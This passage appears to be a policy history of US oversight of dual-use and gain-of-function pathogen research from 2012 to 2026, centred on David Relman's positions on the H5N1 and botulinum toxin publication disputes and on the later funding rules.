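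### What Relman argued in print

On March 27, two days before the meeting began, Relman and Osterholm published *Creating a mammalian-transmissible A/H5N1 influenza virus* (2012), in which they said they spoke for themselves and not for the board. They argued that the useful part of the work was the warning that H5N1 might one day cause a pandemic, and that the world had already received this warning without the methods. They rejected the charge of censorship, but they wrote "We must do better" and did not defend the board's last-minute intervention as a model for the future.

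Relman and Osterholm's larger claim was that life scientists should not make these decisions alone, and that the public and experts without a stake in the work should take part. They based this on what they called a social contract, in which scientists enjoy the privilege of doing research in their communities and owe the public protection from harm in return.

At a 2012 workshop, Greg Kaebnick, a scholar at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, disputed the idea that scientists have a contract with society, according to the National Academies' *Scientists and the Social Contract* (2013). In his view, talk of a contract treats scientists as society's equal partner and tends to become a way for them to secure the privilege of governing themselves. He saw scientists as part of society, with obligations like everyone else. But like Relman, he wanted non-scientists on the bodies that review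 research, so their positions differed little in practice.

Relman opened his 2013 essay, *The Increasingly Compelling Moral Responsibilities of Life Scientists*, by complaining that few of his colleagues had been prepared to assess the risks and benefits dispassionately, and that this lack of leadership had made the debate emotional and often unproductive. He expected such cases to become more frequent. He also agreed with the ethicist David Resnik that precautionary reasoning makes sense when nobody can quantify the risks and benefits.

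### The botulinum toxin

The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* tried redaction in October 2013, when it published a discovery by Stephen Arnon and his colleagues, most of them at the California Department of Public Health. They had found what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and no existing antitoxin worked against this one in the team's tests. At the team's request, the journal withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment.

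The journal's editors asked Relman to comment. He told NPR that the authors had been "responsible and prudent" (WKNO FM, 2013). In his editorial, he described a gray area of information that is too risky to release immediately but that scientists need for developing countermeasures, which makes classification a poor fit. His two main caveats, quoted in CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, were that withholding only buys time, because the data will get out eventually, and that it endangers research if done "casually, arbitrarily, or frequently".

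Fouchier disagreed here too. According to Scientific American, he believed in open publication with very few exceptions and asked why the team had not waited for the antitoxin and then published everything.

That December, Relman and five other past or present board members published an editorial, Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale and colleagues' *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013). They praised the journal for doing what the board had first advised for the H5N1 papers. Imperiale had favored publishing both of those papers, so support for redaction extended beyond the six dissenters. The editorial raised several practical questions without resolving them: who would count as a responsible scientist, how such people would get the data, when the secrecy would end, and whether the arrangement complied with export-control law.

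Access had already become a serious problem. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). Army and NIH scientists had also wanted it so they could test stockpiled treatments. Arnon also refused to give the sequence to other botulinum researchers. One of them, Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014) that without the materials, nobody could check whether the toxin was new. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share them.

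The journal's editors had also wrongly stated that federal officials approved the papers. George Korch of the health department corrected this in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014), writing that officials had not seen the manuscripts and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

Later tests removed most of the original reason for secrecy. In December 2014, the CDC's Robert Tauxe said that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types and that the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected against it (Connecticut Public, 2014). Government scientists published the sequence the same month. A full study by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin followed in June 2015, and its lead author guessed that the California team had used a weaker antitoxin. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019),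 which Arnon co-wrote, confirmed that existing antitoxin works against it, though less potently than against the ordinary type.

These findings do not make the 2013 decision unreasonable, since the only test results then available pointed to an untreatable poison. But the refusal to share the strain and the sequence delayed the discovery that those results were misleading. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* raises the possibility that withholding the sequence increased the risk. In 2015, according to a CIDRAP News summary, Keim thought the journal's redaction had worked, but that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner and the sequence in confidence. Relman had praised the redaction and had not defended the refusal to share. He had hoped that withholding information would allow time for countermeasures, but in this case it delayed government scientists in testing them.

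### The March 2012 policy and the end of Relman's term

The government released its first general policy on dual-use research of concern on March 29, 2012, while the board was considering the flu papers. The policy revived the board's 2007 proposal for a review process and applied to federally funded, unclassified work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If a project might reasonably produce one of seven kinds of result, the funding agency had to decide whether the project counted as dual-use research of concern. If it did, the agency had to weigh the risks and benefits and review a plan to reduce the risks, and it could refuse to fund the work.

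This policy would have flagged the H5N1 experiments for review at the proposal stage, as Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Review would begin long before a paper reached a journal, which addressed one of Relman's complaints. But the policy relied on a fixed list of organisms, an approach he had criticized for years. Keim pointed out that it also did not require review by people without a stake in the research, which Relman and Osterholm had asked for. Epstein adds that the policy held work that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than work with much smaller risks.

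The policy also did not settle how to share sensitive results. In March 2012 the whole board, including the dissenters, had urged the government to build a secure way of giving such results to people who needed them. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) still recommended criteria for redaction and data platforms with different levels of access.

Relman's term on the board ended in 2014, the year the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

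## Rules for pandemic-pathogen research, 2014 to 2026

The 2014 pause followed a run of accidents at federal laboratories, none of which involved an engineered virus. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) describes them. In March, a Department of Agriculture laboratory received samples of a mild bird flu virus that also contained deadly H5N1. In June, about 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax because a high-containment laboratory had not fully killed the bacteria before sharing them. In July, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory at NIH. The CDC called in an outside workgroup on laboratory safety, which included Relman.

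During the bird flu dispute, the NSABB mostly asked what a malicious reader could do with a paper. The accidents gave critics a reason to control the experiments themselves, because redacting a paper does not prevent a technician's mistake.

Scientists split into two camps, as Epstein describes. The Cambridge Working Group wanted laboratories to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively and quantitatively assessed the risks, benefits and safer approaches. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the research safely and that the results were too unpredictable for an accurate assessment.

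On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. The pause covered every agency and was to last until the government had a new policy. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

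### Relman's six considerations

During the pause, NIH hired a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to analyze the risks and benefits, the NSABB worked on recommendations, and the National Academies held two symposia. Relman spoke at the first symposium in December 2014. Shinomiya and colleagues list six things he thought a risk assessment should consider:

1. the properties of the new strains, the consequences of making them, and alternative approaches;
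2. trends in science and technology;
3. how the risks and benefits fall across the world, how much weight each deserves, and whether the result is just;
4. the types of possible misuse, with attention to both safety and security;
5. scientists' moral responsibilities and the public's trust;
6. ways to assess and reduce the risks.

The first item matters most in practice. Relman thought that other methods could answer many of the questions behind these experiments, and that anyone who believed a high-risk experiment was the only way should explain why. He thus put the burden of proof on the researcher, much as he had in the 2012 vote. The third item is harder to act on. People in countries with few vaccines would bear much of the risk of a flu experiment in Wisconsin, but an American funding agency has no obvious way to take their interests into account.

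Relman's list has no threshold for unacceptable risk. Carol Linden, from the federal agency that develops medical countermeasures, told the symposium that risk could not be eliminated but layers of protection could address the legitimate concerns while research continued. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University wanted assessors to state their assumptions early, because optimists and pessimists bring different values to the same assessment.

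### Which experiments deserve special review

In 2015, Relman helped give a more precise answer as one of twelve members of an Infectious Diseases Society of America working group. The other signers included Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who wanted tighter controls, and Casadevall, who has defended the value of these experiments. Their statement is therefore probably a compromise and not a full account of what Relman wanted.

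Frank, Adalja and colleagues (2016), in *Infectious Diseases Society of America and Gain-of-Function Experiments With Pathogens*, urged the NSABB to focus on research likely to produce a pathogen that both spreads easily and causes severe disease in people. This included projects that added one of these properties to a pathogen that already had the other, or enhanced both. They considered resistance to drugs or vaccines a secondary concern. They thought the board's draft definition was too broad because it also covered the routine adaptation of flu viruses to grow in eggs or cells, which vaccine makers had done since the 1940s.

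The group wanted vaccine developers, clinicians, ethicists, risk experts and the public to help judge the research. It did not ask to exclude the scientists who do the experiments, who may understand them best, but it wanted them to disclose their interests. Relman and Osterholm had gone further in 2012, when they asked for decision-makers with no stake in the work.

The group also wanted the board to look harder for safer methods. At the December 2014 symposium, one researcher had shown how to engineer high-risk flu strains to establish an infection only in laboratory animals. Such a strain might let scientists study a dangerous trait with much less risk to the public. The group asked the board to consider the drawbacks of regulation, since good researchers might abandon a field with heavy rules and an uncertain future. Casadevall and Relman had made the same complaint about the select agent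 list.

In December 2015, Relman and two Stanford colleagues, Megan Palmer and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, published *A more systematic approach to biological risk* in *Science*. Their broader criticism was that the government mostly reacted to one controversy after another.

### The case for the experiments

In *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) explain why the safer alternatives demanded in place of such experiments sometimes cannot answer the same question. If a scientist disables a gene and a microbe stops causing disease, the gene is probably responsible, but an unnoticed mutation elsewhere could also explain the change. If restoring the gene brings the disease back, the evidence is much stronger. Oswald Avery's team used similar logic when it made harmless bacteria virulent with material from dead virulent ones,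 which helped establish that genes consist of DNA.

Transmissibility is especially hard to assess. Scientists cannot predict it from a genome or a cell culture, and epidemiologists have no outbreaks to study if a virus has never spread among people. On this view, only an experiment could show that H5N1 had the genetic potential to spread between mammals. Casadevall and colleagues wanted scientists and others to weigh each experiment separately, and thought that leaving some questions unanswered might be riskier than doing the experiments.

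This is a convincing argument against a general ban on gain-of-function research, which Relman had not proposed. It is less convincing as an argument against banning the few experiments that could start a pandemic. If a new virus's transmissibility is unpredictable, nobody can promise beforehand that it will be safe to make. The practical benefits are also uncertain. Shinomiya and colleagues found no evidence that gain-of-function work on SARS-type viruses after 2017 had helped to predict epidemic strains or select vaccine strains, although they admitted that a few years was a short time to judge.

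### The 2017 funding framework

The NSABB finished its recommendations in May 2016, without Relman. It proposed extra review for any project likely to create a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism the researchers started with. Epstein considers this a significant advance because US policy on dual-use research had always depended on lists. The definition was close to the one the infectious-disease group had requested, and it addressed Relman's earlier objection to lists. That does not prove he influenced it, since the board modeled the review process on one HHS had written for H5N1 in 2013.

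A project that met the definition also had to satisfy several conditions to receive funding. There had to be no safer method that would work as well, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, and the work had to be ethically justifiable. Scientific evidence had to show that the pathogen could arise naturally. Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. A laboratory that makes a pathogen that would never arise naturally has created a threat in order to study it, and the results are unlikely to help with a real outbreak.

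The board concluded that some studies should not go ahead, and it wanted oversight to cover private research too. The White House adopted much of the advice in January 2017, but only for federally funded work. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine development, whereas the board had said only that such work would not usually need extra review. HHS issued a framework that December and lifted the pause for its agencies. The other departments did not set up an equivalent process, so the pause still applied to them.

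The HHS framework put review above NIH, but still inside the department that funded the research. This was more independent than letting the funder decide alone, but less independent than Relman had wanted. HHS reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the lower-risk parts of a third, and rejected the fourth.

The figure of four looks low, because 63 of 361 biosafety professionals in a survey Epstein cites said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. Unless that explains the gap, most of the relevant research was escaping review.

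### COVID-19 and the push for wider rules

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, where an institute studied and engineered related coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. In November 2020, Relman argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that preventing the next pandemic required finding out how this one had started. In May 2021, he and 17 other scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural spillover and a laboratory accident both remained viable explanations. They asked for an investigation with independent oversight and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

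Scientists still disagree about how seriously to take that possibility. Casadevall and colleagues dismissed the idea that someone had engineered the virus as "unsubstantiated speculation". In *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (2025), Giordano and DiEuliis thought it highly likely that a precursor of the virus had accidentally escaped from the laboratory, but saw no sign of a deliberate weapon. In 2025, Epstein found no definitive evidence either way.

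Whatever the pandemic's origin, the dispute over it exposed a weakness in the rules. They depended on what someone could reasonably expect an experiment to create, and the funder made that judgment. In the NIH-funded project, scientists in Wuhan put spike proteins from other bat viruses onto a coronavirus and tested the resulting viruses in mice with a human receptor. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it required the researchers to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. According to NIH, the viruses in the project were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it.

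In December 2022, Relman, Lipsitch, Palmer, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and two colleagues published *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* in *Science*. They wanted the rules to cover more research than the 2017 framework did. This was a change of emphasis for Relman, who in 2015 had signed a statement asking the NSABB to narrow its definition. His concern had also moved since the bird flu dispute, from what journals should publish to which experiments the government should allow and how independently it should review them.

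The NSABB gave similar advice in March 2023. COVID-19 had shown that a virus could do enormous damage without being exceptionally deadly, so the board proposed reviewing pathogens that were likely to be "moderately or highly" transmissible and virulent. It also wanted to end the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, merge the separate policies, apply equivalent rules to federally funded work abroad, and make the reviews more transparent.

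### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The White House published a combined policy on May 6, 2024, to take effect a year later. Its first category updated the older rules on dual-use research. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues note in *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) that this category would have covered more than 100 pathogens and toxins, up from 15. The second category covered work likely to create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It included pathogens that caused only moderate disease and ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines.

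Much of the policy matched what Relman and his co-authors had asked for, but there is no evidence that he helped write it. It came out fourteen months after the NSABB's advice, and he joined the White House only in the month of its release. It also fell short of some of his aims by leaving out privately funded research, keeping the main decisions with the funding departments, and retaining a list for the first category.

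The policy also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Reviewers could still reject work on a far-fetched pathogen, because the benefits of research still had to justify its risks. But Epstein could find no good explanation for the change, and he worried that researchers might now argue that almost any gain in basic knowledge was worth the danger.

On May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

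According to Godbold and colleagues, researchers and NIH's policy office both reportedly struggled to apply the order's definition consistently. Searching for the phrase "gain of function" would not have helped much. The team found the phrase in about 20,100 papers, mostly on human genetics, and judged only 145 of them to concern dangerous research. Most studies that met the criteria never used it.

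NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it differs greatly from the highly transmissible, highly virulent pathogens that Relman's group singled out in 2015.

### What is in force in December 2026

The United States Government (2026) adopted the replacement policy on July 20, more than a year after the order. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of requiring extra review. To meet the definition, a project must both seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

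The seven outcomes come almost word for word from a list the NSABB adopted in 2006. The board offered them only as examples, but they now form half of a funding ban. The ban is wider than the 2006 list in one way, because its item on defeating immunity or a vaccine no longer exempts work with a clinical or agricultural justification. Reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but it is unclear how much that can help a project that otherwise meets the definition.

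Research that only *might* have one of these outcomes can still get money, but it has to pass several checks first:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might qualify and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyze the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
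3. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A single independent body, serving the whole government, reviews the material and advises the agency, ideally within 90 days.

The independent body comes closer than anything else in these rules to what Relman requested. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and must include experts in ethics, security and public health as well as microbiology. It must publish an annual report and may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists found no problem. But the person who wants to do the experiment still judges it first, and the body might miss a project that person wrongly clears. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding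 for up to five years, which could also encourage caution about harmless work.

The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Relman and other scientists warned about them in *Science* in December 2024.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard. Many scientists disagreed. 虎嗅网 reported that Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believed it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of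 the American Society for Microbiology, who would have preferred investment in safe facilities and training to a ban.

Lipsitch's worry seems justified. Relman had long wanted a policy without a list of organisms, and this one has none, but it also lacks a narrow definition, so much depends on how officials interpret "significant" and "substantial". The 2015 statement had warned about rules that cover low-risk work, and the paused tuberculosis projects suggest that the policy is already doing this.

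The ban took effect before the arrangements for reviewing borderline projects were ready. The government had until October 18 to set up the independent body. The policy sets the deadline for the agencies' guidance at 120 days (November 17, 2026) in one place and 180 days (January 16, 2027) in another. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), used the earlier date and kept flagged projects on hold until NIH had its own requirements. NIH's policy page, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, also lists them as paused, so the new review process was probably not yet working in early December.

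The NSABB has no role under the new policy, although its advice shaped the rules of 2017 and 2024. The White House science office will review the policy at least every four years, in consultation with the agencies. In 2016 the board had recommended that a public advisory body take part in such evaluations.

### Research the rules do not reach

The government cannot ban privately funded work unless Congress acts. For now, institutions that receive federal life-science funding must check all their research and report privately funded projects of this kind each year. The policy strongly encourages institutions without such funding to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts.

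Other countries can also continue the research. Giordano and DiEuliis warned that American limits might give rivals an opportunity, and they preferred strict oversight and a global regulator to a ban. Shinomiya and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research. Relman's 2014 list included the worldwide spread of risks and benefits, which a US funding rule can address only in part.

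US rules can influence some foreign research because American money has paid for important work abroad, including Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam and the coronavirus research in Wuhan. The 2026 policy bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern and allows it elsewhere abroad only where local oversight is adequate. This gives laboratories that want American grants a reason to meet American standards, but it does not constrain a government that pays for its own program.

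A further problem is that a scientist may use an AI model to design a new pathogen without making anything. Relman's White House brief had touched on this problem through the security of genomic data. US government policy does not prohibit this purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to create or modify the organism. A group of agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together, but the policy gives the group no power to stop a design from circulating.
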